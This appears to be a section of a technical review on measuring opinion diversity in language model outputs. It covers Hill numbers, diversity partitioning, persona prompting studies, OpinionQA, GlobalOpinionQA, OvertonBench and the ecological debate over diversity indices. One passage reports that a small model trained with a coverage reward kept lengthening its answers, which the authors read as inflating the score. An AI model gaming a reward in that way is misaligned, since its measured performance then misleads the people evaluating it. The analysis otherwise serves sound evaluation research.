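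Taking account of similarity between views doesn't solve the problem. In *Phylogenetic beta diversity, similarity, and differentiation measures based on Hill numbers*, Chiu, Jost and Chao (2014) criticised the measure $(\gamma - \alpha)/\gamma$, which ecologists had built from Rao's quadratic entropy. If all the views are completely dissimilar, this measure equals 1 minus the ratio that made the birds of Costa Rica and Indonesia look nearly identical, so it has the same fault.

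Subtraction does work for Shannon entropy. In both examples the entropy of the pool exceeds the average entropy of the prompts by 0.69, which is $\ln 2$, and converting this to an effective number gives 2. At order 1 the two sides of the dispute therefore agree:

$$\beta = e^{H_\gamma - H_\alpha}, \qquad H_\alpha = \sum_j w_j H_j$$

Here $H_\gamma$ is the entropy of the pooled answers, $H_j$ is the entropy of the answers to prompt $j$, and $w_j$ is that prompt's weight. The same rule can split variety across several levels. For example, an overall effective number of 1.98 might be the product of 1.5 within a prompt, 1.2 between prompts and 1.1 between models.

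Subtracting one prompt's effective number from the pool's gives how many more views the pool contains than that prompt does. In the first example, this is $40 - 20 = 20$. The difference may help someone decide whether a second prompt is worth adding, but it doesn't measure how much the prompts differ.

### Prompts with unequal weights

Division has its own weakness when the units differ in size. Suppose 90% of the answers come from a prompt with 20 equally common views, 10% come from a prompt with one other view, and the researcher measures diversity at order 2. The pool's effective number is 19.8. The usual average at this order, a harmonic mean weighted by $w_j$, gives an alpha of 6.9. Beta is then 2.87, as if the two prompts were equivalent to nearly three distinct ones.

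Jost's proofs lead to a different average, in which each unit counts in proportion to $w_j^q$. This makes beta 1.22 in the example, whichever of the two prompts is the varied one. At order 1 the two averages are the same, and beta is 1.38. Order 1 is therefore the safest choice when some prompts are much more common than others. A researcher who needs order 2 can avoid the problem by giving every prompt the same weight.

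An average can also hide one unusual prompt. Reeve, Leinster and colleagues (2014), in *How to partition diversity*, argue that the separate figures for each unit are the most useful information. They accept most of Jost's conditions but reject the requirement that alpha and beta completely determine gamma. Their framework also takes a similarity matrix, so it extends the Leinster–Cobbold index to groups of prompts or models.

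Their measure can be applied to the two questions from the section on wording. A model favoured expansion in 90% of its answers to a general question and in 20% when the question mentioned people who rely on cars, and nine in ten users asked the general one. At order 1, gamma is 1.58, alpha is 1.41 and beta is 1.12. Calculated separately, beta is 1.02 for the general question and 2.60 for the one about people who rely on cars. The second question gets very different answers but is too rare to raise the overall beta much, so the overall figure makes wording seem to matter little. A sensible model might well answer the second question differently because it raises a new consideration, so the difference isn't necessarily instability.

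### Personas

Persona prompting means telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person. Researchers use it to simulate surveys and focus groups, which need varied answers. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) tested how much variety persona prompting adds and whether the form of the conversation also affects variety.

Yao's experiment used seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5, and 100 open-ended questions from real users. Yao tested every combination of five levels of persona and three kinds of conversation. The levels ran from no persona, through a single sentence naming an occupation, to a profile with a biography of about 150 words. Every level with a persona used the same 20 imaginary people. In the simplest kind of conversation, each person gave one answer. In the second, each answered and then received two neutral follow-up questions. In the third,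 five of them held a three-round group discussion.

Another model then extracted the separate opinions from each answer, and Yao measured the mean distance between the opinions' embeddings. The table below shows the averages over the seven models for single answers. Its last column gives each distance as an effective number at order 2.

| Persona | Mean distance | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
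| None | 0.599 | 2.50 |
| Occupation | 0.659 | 2.93 |
| Plus name, age, race, gender and place | 0.652 | 2.87 |
| Plus education, income, religion and politics | 0.655 | 2.90 |
| Plus biography | 0.672 | 3.05 |

The one-sentence occupation accounted for about four fifths of the total gain and increased the distance for every model, by 0.028 to 0.085. Adding demographic details reduced the distance for Gemini, Kimi and GPT-5.4-mini.

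Simpler methods added much less diversity. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 added at most 0.004 for any of the five models tested, and an instruction to consider diverse perspectives added at most 0.015. The occupation sentence added about 2.5 times as much as the best of these simpler methods, which gave the model one of five personality descriptions, such as "analytical, cautious".

Yao calls these figures alpha diversity because the unit is the whole experimental condition. If the unit is one persona, they are gamma diversity, because they pool the opinions of all 20 personas. The gain could come entirely from differences between personas, even if each expresses no more views than the plain model does.

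Yao's check against human judgment concerns variety within a persona. Annotators compared 42 pairs of answers, one from a persona with only an occupation and one from the same persona with demographic details. They found the answer from the occupation-only persona broader in 38.1% of judgments and the answer from the more detailed persona broader in 28.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because each answer came from one persona, the check provides little evidence about the variety of the pool, as Yao partly acknowledges.

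In a second comparison, annotators disagreed with the embeddings. The embeddings showed slightly more variety for most models when personas had a full biography instead of only an occupation, but annotators found the biography answer broader in 27.4% of judgments and the occupation answer broader in 44.0%. The embeddings may be picking up biographical detail. For example, when asked why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women, a persona with a full biography mentioned girls in class who get called bossy, which is a new example of much the same position.

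### Different conversations, different opinions

Yao also grouped the opinions into clusters and counted how many clusters from one kind of conversation had no close match in another. Between the follow-up interviews and the group discussions, an average of 79% had no match. Some mismatch would occur even between two samples from the same source, so Yao split one set of answers randomly in half and found that 29% of the clusters in one half had no match in the other. Yao subtracts this from the 79% and concludes that about half of the opinion clusters from each kind of conversation are truly absent from the other, and recommends running both.

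The true figure is probably lower. The 29% comes from DeepSeek's answers without personas, which vary less than answers with them, and two samples from a more varied source will differ in more clusters by chance. When the conversation stayed the same and only the choice of five people from the 20 changed, 59% to 82% of clusters were unmatched, depending on the model. Those samples were smaller and contained different people, so they don't provide a proper baseline either. A second run of the same conversation with the same five people would provide one.

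Another drawback of group discussion was that detailed personas added less variety. With samples cut to a common size, going from no persona to a full biography raised the number of clusters by 82% in the follow-up interviews and 46% in single answers, but only 15% in discussions. Personas who can read each other's replies seem to converge. Telling them to disagree didn't help. In a separate test on one model, it raised the number of opinions per question from 72 to 120, but the mean distance between them fell slightly.

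For a second comparison between conditions, Yao used an additive beta, which is the Vendi score of two pooled sets of opinions minus the weighted average of their separate scores (alpha). Because these scores are effective numbers, the difference grows with alpha. If two sets have nothing in common, their additive beta is $2 - 1 = 1$ when each contains one view and $40 - 20 = 20$ when each contains 20, although the ratio of the pooled score to alpha is 2 in both cases.

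The published results show the same effect. Between answers with no persona and answers with an occupation, the additive beta is 7.13 for Grok and 4.04 for Llama, but a rough calculation from the published averages gives a ratio of about 1.21 for both models. Grok's opinions were more varied to begin with, so its higher additive beta doesn't mean that the occupation changed them proportionally more.

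Correcting for chance makes the additive version more misleading. Yao's chance baseline for this version, again from random halves of DeepSeek's answers, is 4.01. Subtracting it leaves 3.12 for Grok and almost nothing for Llama, as if the occupation had made no difference to Llama's opinions. The finding about unshared clusters does not depend on the additive formula.

### Simulated people

In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) applied this split to simulated people. For each model, they asked 150 simulated people which colour they associate with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation", and drew two answers per word from each person. If everyone is equally unsure about a word, one person's two answers differ as much as two people's answers do. If people have settled but different associations, each person's answers are close together and different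 people's are far apart. A much larger distance between people's answers than within one person's therefore indicates a population whose members really differ.

Human participants scored 15.82 on the study's measure of this gap, higher than any of the eight models with enough valid answers. Versions trained on human or AI preferences generally scored lower than their counterparts without such training. All were small models with 7 billion parameters, well behind current ones.

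However, the printed formula has a flaw because it takes the absolute difference between the two distances for each person before averaging over people. Suppose a word has two possible colours, 60 units apart. In the first population, everyone picks between them at random each time. In the second, half the people always pick one colour and half always pick the other. The difference is 30 for every person in both populations, so the formula gives them the same score, which is the same confusion as between models C and D. Averaging each distance over people before subtracting would avoid this problem, giving 0 for the first population and 30 for the second. If the researchers used the printed formula, the low scores may partly mean that the models' colours varied less overall.

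In Murthy and colleagues' control conditions, prompts began with a text on an unrelated topic instead of a persona, either in normal or scrambled word order. These texts increased variety more than personas or a higher temperature did. Some of the gain from occupations in Yao's experiment may therefore come from giving the model 20 different prompts instead of one. The experiment can't rule this out because it had no condition with 20 irrelevant texts.

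A second task asked which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. The answers were used to estimate the probability that a population held more than one concept of each. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models scored lower on both and generally showed no more variety about politicians than about animals. A survey of simulated voters would be a poor substitute for a real one if they all saw politicians the same way.

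### One long answer or many short ones

The unit can also be a single answer. Suppose one model says yes in half of its answers to a controversial question and no in the other half, while another gives both sides every time. If a researcher counts each mention of a position, gamma is 2 for both models. The first model has an alpha of 1 and a beta of 2, while the second has an alpha of 2 and a beta of 1. A study that only compares answers with each other will find no diversity in the second model.

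*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) argues that post-training causes this kind of shift. It compares the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with its chat version on 434 controversial questions, with five answers to each.

| | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 37 | 412 |
| Word overlap between answers (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.36 |

The chat version's answers were much more alike than the base version's. But when GPT-4 sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other", far more of the chat version's presented both sides, while most of the base version's took only one. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, the chat version had less distributional pluralism but more Overton pluralism.

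Length can't fully explain the rise in overlap, although longer texts tend to share more words. GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions averaged only 98 words and overlapped even more, at 0.45.

Lake and colleagues then checked whether the chat version had lost useful content. On 50 open-ended questions, they had GPT-4 rate how helpful each base answer was and how much of it the chat answer covered. Base answers with a lot of content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful, so they attribute most of the apparent loss of diversity to better quality control and to combining several answers into one.

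This is a good reason to check the variety within long answers before concluding that a model has narrowed. It is weaker evidence that no views were lost, because the judge, GPT-4, was itself a post-trained model. If it rated an unusual opinion as unhelpful, losing that opinion would count as an improvement. The explanation also can't account for the narrowing in the King's College London study of climate solutions, which asked for a single sentence and so left little room to combine several answers.

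### One model or many

Using several narrow models adds variety only if beta between them is high. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests and measured similarity as the cosine similarity of embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some models wrote identical sentences. For example, two versions of Qwen proposed the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

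These figures allow a rough estimate of beta at order 2, where the Leinster–Cobbold index is 1 divided by the average similarity. The published distribution implies an average similarity of about 0.86 within a model, so alpha is about 1.16. If the average similarity between models is about 0.77, the middle of the published range, pooling all 25 models gives a gamma of about 1.29. Beta is therefore about 1.1 out of a possible 25, which means that replacing one model with 25 raises the effective number by only about a tenth.

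Much of this apparent uniformity may come from the embeddings, since answers to one request share a subject. Jiang and colleagues report that random answers from the whole collection have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but they note that this is not a baseline for answers to the same request. A better baseline would be the similarity between different people's answers to that request.

The requests were also mostly creative or practical, so the result may not apply to values. But in Zhang and colleagues' training experiments on values, asking one model for a range of replies helped much more than adding models did, which is consistent with that result.

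## Comparing a model's spread of opinion with a human population's

Suppose 70% of a city's residents want to expand car-free streets broadly, 20% want exemptions and 10% want to keep current access. A model gives the same three answers 10%, 20% and 70% of the time, respectively. Its Hill numbers equal the public's at every order (2.23 at order 1, for example), because Hill numbers don't depend on which view has which share. Yet 60% of the model's answers would have to change to match public opinion.

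A model that gives each answer as often as the public does must also match the public's diversity of opinion, but it can have the same diversity while favoring different answers. To measure how closely the model matches the public, researchers calculate a distance between the two distributions of answers.

### Three distances

Let $h_i$ be the share of people who hold view $i$ and $m_i$ the share of the model's answers that express it. The total variation distance, which Meister and colleagues used for their survey tests, is

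$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |h_i - m_i|$$

It is the fraction of answers that would have to change.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, $a_i = (h_i + m_i)/2$:

$$JS = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i \log_2\frac{h_i}{a_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i m_i \log_2\frac{m_i}{a_i}$$

In the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a view with a share of zero in one distribution adds nothing to that distribution's sum. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no views in common. Its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance.

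Jo fitted temperatures to human answers using the Wasserstein distance, which is how far answers would have to move, on average, for one distribution to match the other. The views therefore need positions on a scale, and dividing the distance by the length of that scale gives a number from 0 to 1.

The table compares four models with the public's shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Model's shares | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon distance | Wasserstein, 0 to 1 | Effective number, $q = 1$ |
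|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.23 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 1.89 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.45 |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 1.84 |

In the first row, the misplaced answers have moved to the opposite end of the scale, and in the second only to the compromise in the middle. Total variation is the same for both because it treats all views as equally far apart. Jensen–Shannon also ignores the order of the views, and its two values differ slightly only because the shares differ. The Wasserstein distance is half as large for the second model, but this assumes that the compromise lies exactly halfway between the other two positions.

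The last row is a case from Wu and Bodhwani in which the model never expresses a view held by one person in ten, yet the total variation distance is only 0.10. The model in the row above expresses all three views but has the same total variation and Wasserstein distances. Of the three distances, only Jensen–Shannon is larger for the model with the missing view. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the public from the model becomes infinite if the model never gives an answer that some people give. This is too harsh for samples, since a rare view can be absent from 100 answers by chance. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking for missing views separately and reporting the result next to the distance.

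They also ask researchers to state which version of Jensen–Shannon they used. The last row's value is 0.24 as a distance with base 2 logarithms, but 0.04 as a divergence with natural logarithms.

Random error in survey samples also pushes the measured distance up, because a distance can't be negative. A model that matched the public perfectly would still have an average total variation distance of about 0.05 from a survey of 100 people, and about 0.015 from a survey of 1,000. For a small group, a distance of 0.05 may be as good as any model could achieve.

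### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Much of the work that scores language models against opinion polls builds on two datasets from 2023. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first, OpinionQA. The dataset has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 American polls by the Pew Research Center, with the answers of the whole sample and of 60 demographic groups. The researchers compared the probabilities that nine models gave to the answer letters with the shares of respondents who chose each answer.

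They chose the Wasserstein distance because most of the questions have ordered answers. If everyone answered "a great deal", total variation would count a model that always answered "a fair amount" as no better than one that always answered "not at all". Wasserstein requires a position on the scale for each answer, so they spaced the options equally, put a final option such as "neither" at the average position of the others, and left out refusals. A model's score is 1 minus the distance, averaged over the questions.

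All 60 groups were closer to the American public as a whole than any model was. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, one of the most heavily tuned models, typically assigned more than 99% of the probability to a single option. Its answers were close to the most common opinion among liberals and moderates but did not reflect the disagreement within those groups. For instance, it put approval of Joe Biden at over 99%.

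A model can score well by spreading its probability evenly across the options, which is a weakness when the scores are used to measure diversity. If the public's shares on a four-point scale are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.83, while one that always picks the most popular answer scores 0.67. The published scores by ideology are in a similar range. A small untuned model called ada scored highest for every group, between 0.79 and 0.82, while text-davinci-003 scored between 0.66 and 0.72. Ada may have led partly because it spread its probability evenly, which requires no information about public opinion.

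The other dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, extended the comparison to many countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built it for *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, using 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. They scored the similarity between an Anthropic model's answers and each country's as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions. The model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

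The model's answers were also much less varied than people's. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. Among people, 41% in the United States, 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia chose that answer.

Telling the model to answer as someone from a particular country brought its answers closer to that country's on average, but it sometimes replaced one narrow distribution with another. On whether sex between unmarried adults is acceptable, the model by default gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When asked how someone from Russia would answer, it gave "morally unacceptable" 73.9% and "morally acceptable" 0.5%. Among Russians surveyed, about 31% chose "morally unacceptable" and 42% chose "morally acceptable". Asking the questions in Russian, without naming the country, left the model's answers closer to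 American than to Russian opinion.

### Results for newer models

Published scores can't be compared to measure progress since 2023, even when they use the same dataset. For example, *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) tested models on GlobalOpinionQA in two ways. One test used 331 two-option and 638 four-point questions, and the other used 560 questions for 15 countries. The paper warns that scores from the first test are not comparable with other evaluations on the same dataset.

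Recent results depend heavily on what researchers ask a model to do. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) distinguishes emulation, in which the model answers as individual people and the researcher adds up the answers, from estimation, in which the model estimates the distribution of answers itself.

Current models can estimate survey results with small average errors and still flatten the differences between groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) had Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 estimate survey results for particular groups. Their average total variation distance from the real answers was about 0.06, but a statistical model based on demographics did nearly as well, at 0.068. In 382 cases, a group differed from its country by more than sampling noise, and the Claude models gave the national figure in 14% to 20% of them.

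Emulation still does badly in some tests. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gave survey questions on eight issues to 640 simulated Koreans. The share choosing a given answer was off by an average of 31 percentage points for GPT-6-sol, compared with 30 for the much older GPT-4.1-mini. The other four models did no worse than GPT-6-sol, and the best was off by 23. In a similar test with simulated Americans, 97% to 100% of GPT-6-sol's personas gave the same answer on three of five questions. The main comparison used a temperature of 0, where every persona gives its most likely answer, which may explain part of the result.

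The two studies used different questions and populations, so the size of the gap between their results means little. The gap is still consistent with Meister and colleagues' finding that models describe a group's opinions better than they simulate them.

In *SimBench* (2025), instruction-tuned models generally matched people's answers better than base models did on questions where people largely agreed, and worse where people disagreed. One would expect this if tuning concentrates a model's answers. Because of this difference, a benchmark's designers can change which kind of model ranks higher by changing the proportion of contested questions.

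### Errors that an average hides

A model can match a population's overall distribution of opinion exactly and still misrepresent every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size. In one group, 80% of people choose option A, and in the other, 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still predicts 50% overall, so its total variation distance from the population is zero, but its distance from each group is 0.6.

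A model can match human answers to each question separately and still misrepresent how the answers are related. For example, it might give two policies the right level of support among simulated people but miss that supporters of one tend to oppose the other. Williams and colleagues tested for this by calculating which survey answers rise and fall together across ten demographic groups, then correlating the simulated pattern with the human one. The patterns from two random halves of the human data correlated at 0.999. Persona prompting reached only 0.16, and versions of Phi-3 trained on each group's online posts reached 0.09, even though those versions matched the answers to individual questions better.

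Predicting individuals and matching a population can also conflict. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that prompt changes that improve agreement with individuals can worsen the fit to the overall distribution. Suppose, for example, that each person in a survey has a 70% chance of supporting a policy, and we know nothing else about them. Predicting that everyone supports it is right 70% of the time but makes the population look unanimous. Predicting support at random for each person, with a 70% chance, gives the right distribution but is correct only 58% of the time.

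### OvertonBench

All of these tests concern distributional pluralism. Overton pluralism needs a different comparison, because a single answer can contain several views and has no shares to match against a population's. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured it by asking people whether a model's answer represented them. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, uses 60 questions. Fifteen are political questions from an earlier study of perceived slant. The other 45 come from the PRISM dataset and cover subjects such as family and religion.

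The researchers recruited 1,208 people to match the American population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three questions in their own words. For each question, they also rated how well answers from eight models represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully"). Finally, they voted on at least ten statements written by other participants, indicating whether they agreed with each one.

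An algorithm then grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one view. A model covers a view if the people in that group rate its answer at least 4 on average. The fraction of views that an answer covers is its viewpoint coverage, and the OvertonScore is the model's average coverage over all the questions. A weighted version counts each view by the share of participants who hold it.

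Using votes avoids relying on embeddings. Members of a group approved of 85% of the statements by others in their group and 49% of those by outsiders. This gap is weaker evidence for the groups than it looks, because the algorithm formed the groups from the same votes.

| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Covering one view per question | 0.17 | |
| Covering only the largest view | | 0.52 |
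| Gemma 3 27B, the lowest | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3, the highest | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Views covered by at least one model | 0.69 | 0.77 |

A hypothetical model that represented only the largest group on every question would have a higher weighted score than seven of the eight real models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings may vary more within large groups, which would make it harder for a model to reach an average of 4. All eight models together still failed to cover nearly a third of the views.

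Most differences between the models were too small to be statistically significant, and the ranking depended on the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest unweighted score on the political questions and DeepSeek V3 the lowest. On the PRISM questions, DeepSeek V3 was highest and o4-mini second lowest.

On the question about gun control, the treatment of rare views made a large difference to o4-mini's score. The algorithm found six views. The model covered the view that gun laws should be stricter, which 61% of participants held, and a mixed position held by about 5%. Its unweighted score was therefore 2/6, or 0.33, but its weighted score was about 0.66. The choice between the two scores, like the choice of order for a Hill number, depends on how much a rare view should count.

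The other seven models covered none of the six views, not even the majority's. Their answers may well have mentioned stricter laws, but a group can read an answer that gives both sides and still not feel "mostly represented". The OvertonScore measures whether people feel represented, which is a more demanding test than whether an answer mentions their position.

Each question had only about 60 participants, and the algorithm could treat a single person as a group. On universal basic income, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and o4-mini each scored 0.17 for covering one of six views, but their weighted scores of 0.017 imply that only one participant held it. A sample this small can also miss rare views, since a view held by 1% of Americans has a 55% chance of not appearing among 60 people. The weighted score is less affected by both problems.

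The threshold of 4 is also a choice. Poole-Dayan and colleagues repeated the analysis with thresholds from 3.6 to 3.9, though none above 4, and described the rankings as highly robust. The same three models stayed on top, but the typical rank correlation with the original unweighted ranking was 0.64, which means about five of the 28 pairs of models changed order.

### Coverage and perceived neutrality

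For seven of the models, Poole-Dayan and colleagues could compare scores on the 15 political questions with people's earlier ratings of the models' political slant. Models with higher OvertonScores tended to seem less neutral (a correlation of −0.41), possibly because a bland, centrist answer can seem neutral but leave many people's views unrepresented. This is weak evidence, since a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance among seven models, but neutrality and coverage would be different properties even without it.

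### Replacing the human raters

New human ratings are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them for the political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the resulting scores and the human ones. But they replaced the ratings of only one model at a time, so the other seven scores in each ranking still came from people. When all eight predicted scores are compared with the eight human ones, the rank correlation is only about 0.26. This low correlation is mostly due to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked first in Gemini's predictions and seventh in the human ratings.

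All available scores for newer models rely on automated ratings of this kind. Based on Gemini's predictions, Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19 on the political questions, compared with 0.36 for o4-mini. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, used an adjusted version of the full benchmark with another Gemini model as the judge. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.44 on it, even when explicitly asked for several perspectives. These results don't suggest that newer models are close to full coverage, but the judges are too unreliable to rank the models.

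### Coverage and validity

A model could raise its coverage by listing every position it can think of. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity. If $O_H$ is the set of views that people support and $O_M$ is the set in the model's answer, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_H|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_M|}$$

Suppose people hold five views on a question. An answer with just four of them has a coverage of 0.8 and a validity of 1. An answer with all five, plus five that nobody holds, has a coverage of 1 but a validity of 0.5. OvertonBench measures only coverage, so it does not directly penalize the second answer.

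This problem matters in practice when models are trained for coverage. Fu and colleagues rewarded small models for matching as many views from a reference list as possible. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 0.43 on their version of OvertonBench, almost as high as GPT-5.4. When they removed a second reward, which favoured distinct views, a 3-billion-parameter model's answers kept getting longer, which they interpret as a way of inflating coverage. The second reward stabilised the length. It also discourages repetition, but an invented view that differs from the others would still count as distinct, so the reward can't replace a measure of validity.

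Validity also depends on how complete the list of human views is. A real but uncommon opinion counts as invalid if nobody in the sample held it. Wu and Bodhwani add that researchers should record who proposed each view and who judged it reasonable. This matters for Fu and colleagues' reference list because a language model wrote its perspectives and people only reviewed them afterwards. Opinions that models rarely produce may be missing from such a list, and then no answer would lose points for omitting them.

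### Whose opinions to match

Every distance in this section requires a reference population. Some studies compare a model with a base model or a web search instead, but neither is a group of people with known opinions.

For the question about car-free streets, the natural reference population is the city's residents, though commuters and shop owners from outside may also deserve to be included. For a chatbot with users around the world, the choice of population can change the target a lot. On democracy and the economy, the average of the American and Russian figures for a strong economy is 62% if the two countries count equally. It falls to about 54% if every person counts equally, because the United States has more than twice as many people as Russia.

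A national average also hides disagreement within the country, as Durmus and colleagues acknowledge. Dividing respondents into narrower groups reduces this problem but leaves fewer people in each. If a survey includes 50 people from a group and 10% of them hold a view, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. A model's answers may therefore differ from the survey result yet be closer to the group's actual opinion. Wu and Bodhwani suggest reporting the size of each group and checking whether finer divisions reveal differences larger than the noise.

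Hardly any research on Overton pluralism has tried different reference populations. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found four that tested Overton pluralism against human views, all using a general population. None tested which views people in a particular country or subgroup consider reasonable. OvertonBench's participants were all English speakers in the United States, so its scores measure coverage of American opinion.

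A close match between a model's opinions and a population's may not be desirable. Santurkar and colleagues note that a model that perfectly represented human opinions could also reproduce human biases, and they offer OpinionQA as a probe, not as a benchmark to optimise without thought. Wu and Bodhwani similarly distinguish learning what people believe from deciding what a system should do about it. For example, a tool for public debate might give a minority's arguments more space than its share of the population would warrant.

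### When a narrow range is correct

If 95% of a population hold one view and 5% hold another, the effective number of views at order 1 is 1.22. A model that splits its answers evenly between the two views has an effective number of 2 and a total variation distance of 0.45 from the population. A model that always gives the majority view has an effective number of 1 and a distance of 0.05, so it is much closer to public opinion even though it is less diverse and never expresses the minority view.

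The same applies to differences between groups. If men and women answer a question alike, a model that assigns them different answers produces a disagreement that doesn't exist, probably from a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions on which groups agree to detect this error.

Existing benchmarks often leave out questions on which nearly everyone agrees. Poole-Dayan and colleagues dropped political questions of this kind, and Santurkar and colleagues used 500 highly contentious questions to test whether models can take on a group's opinions. This makes sense for studying disagreement, but a model that presents every question as contested would not score lower on these tests for doing so.

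## Whether any diversity index is neutral

When 95% of the public holds one view, a diversity index ranks a model that splits its answers evenly above a model that matches the public. The formula doesn't imply that the first model is better, but people generally think diversity is good, so a high score sounds like praise. Ecologists have argued for more than fifty years about whether a diversity index can be free of value judgements.

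### Hurlbert's objection

In *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity* (1971), Hurlbert complained that ecologists had defined diversity in so many ways that the term conveyed only "something to do with community structure". The more serious objection was that an index combining richness with evenness has to give each some weight, and Hurlbert saw no objective way to choose the weights. Hurlbert therefore concluded that communities have no natural order on a scale of diversity, and that "diversity per se does not exist".

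Hurlbert proposed dropping the word "diversity" and calculating quantities with a plain meaning. One is the probability that two individuals that meet belong to different species, which is the Gini–Simpson index without self-comparisons. This probability matters to an insect searching for its host plant in a forest where neighbouring trees are rarely the same species. Hurlbert also converted it into a number of equally common species, $1/\sum p_i^2$, now known as the Hill number of order 2, but hoped nobody would call it a diversity.

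Another of these quantities is the average number of species an animal meets in a given number of encounters. The equivalent for a language model is the average number of different views a person sees in a given number of answers.

| Answers read | 2 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.35 | 1.90 | 2.06 | 2.61 | 4.98 |
| Model B | 1.50 | 1.94 | 1.97 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

On average, someone who asks about car-free streets two to five times will see more different views from model B, but someone who asks six or more times will see more from model A. Hurlbert describes the same reversal for animals. Which of two communities is richer may depend on how far an animal roams.

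### The dispute over "true" diversity

Jost answered Hurlbert directly in 2006, arguing that diversity is a meaningful concept but that biologists had confused it with the indices they used to measure it. Jost argued that converting an index to an effective number gives the true diversity.

The conversion fixes the units, but an ecologist still has to choose an index first, and with it the order $q$. Leinster's later theorem does not determine $q$ either. Jost prefers order 1 because it weighs species exactly by frequency, but someone who thinks rare views deserve extra weight could object that whether to weigh views this way is the question in dispute.

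The two sides also interpret the same numbers differently. For 2, 10 and 100 equally common species, the Gini–Simpson index is 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99. Jost considers it a dangerous flaw that the index barely rises from 10 species to 100. Hurlbert took this as information about encounters, since an animal in a forest with ten equally common species already meets a different species nine times out of ten. Both interpretations are correct, but Jost is asking how many species there are, while Hurlbert was asking how often an animal meets a different one.

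Hoffmann and Hoffmann (2008), in *Is there a "true" diversity?*, objected that Jost's true diversity is not what its name suggests. Jost replied in 2009 and made a more modest case a decade later. In *What do we mean by diversity?*, Jost (2019) calls settling the meaning of diversity by definition a "cheap solution" and argues that effective numbers are useful because they support the percentages and ratios biologists were already calculating. Jost also accepts that the ranking of two communities is ambiguous when their profiles cross, and that the concept is imperfect because it treats all species as equally different.

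The later position is easier to defend. A researcher who wants to report that a model lost half its variety should use a measure for which "half" makes sense, such as an effective number. An effective number isn't needed just to find out how often two answers disagree.

### A contested concept

*From metrics to meaning* (Newman and Peres-Neto, 2025) argues that disagreement about diversity will never end and that this is not a failure. It classes diversity as an "essentially contested concept", a term from the philosopher W. B. Gallie. People disagree about such concepts, which include justice and democracy, because they value different things, so more data cannot settle the disagreement.

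Their main illustration is a biologist who must recommend which of two sites to open to development. One site has more species, but the other's species are more evenly represented, so the sites' diversity profiles cross. The choice of which order of diversity to use depends on what the biologist thinks is worth protecting, because no fact about the sites determines it. Governments face the same problem. The global biodiversity agreement of 2022 covers areas of "high biodiversity importance", but acknowledges that these have no single definition and leaves each country to decide which areas qualify.

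Philosophers had reached similar conclusions earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Norton argued in 1994 that there would never be a single objective measure of biodiversity, and that understanding biodiversity better would make such a measure less likely. Bocchi, in *Biodiversity Skepticism and Measurement Practices*, discusses philosophers who would go further and eliminate the concept of biodiversity.

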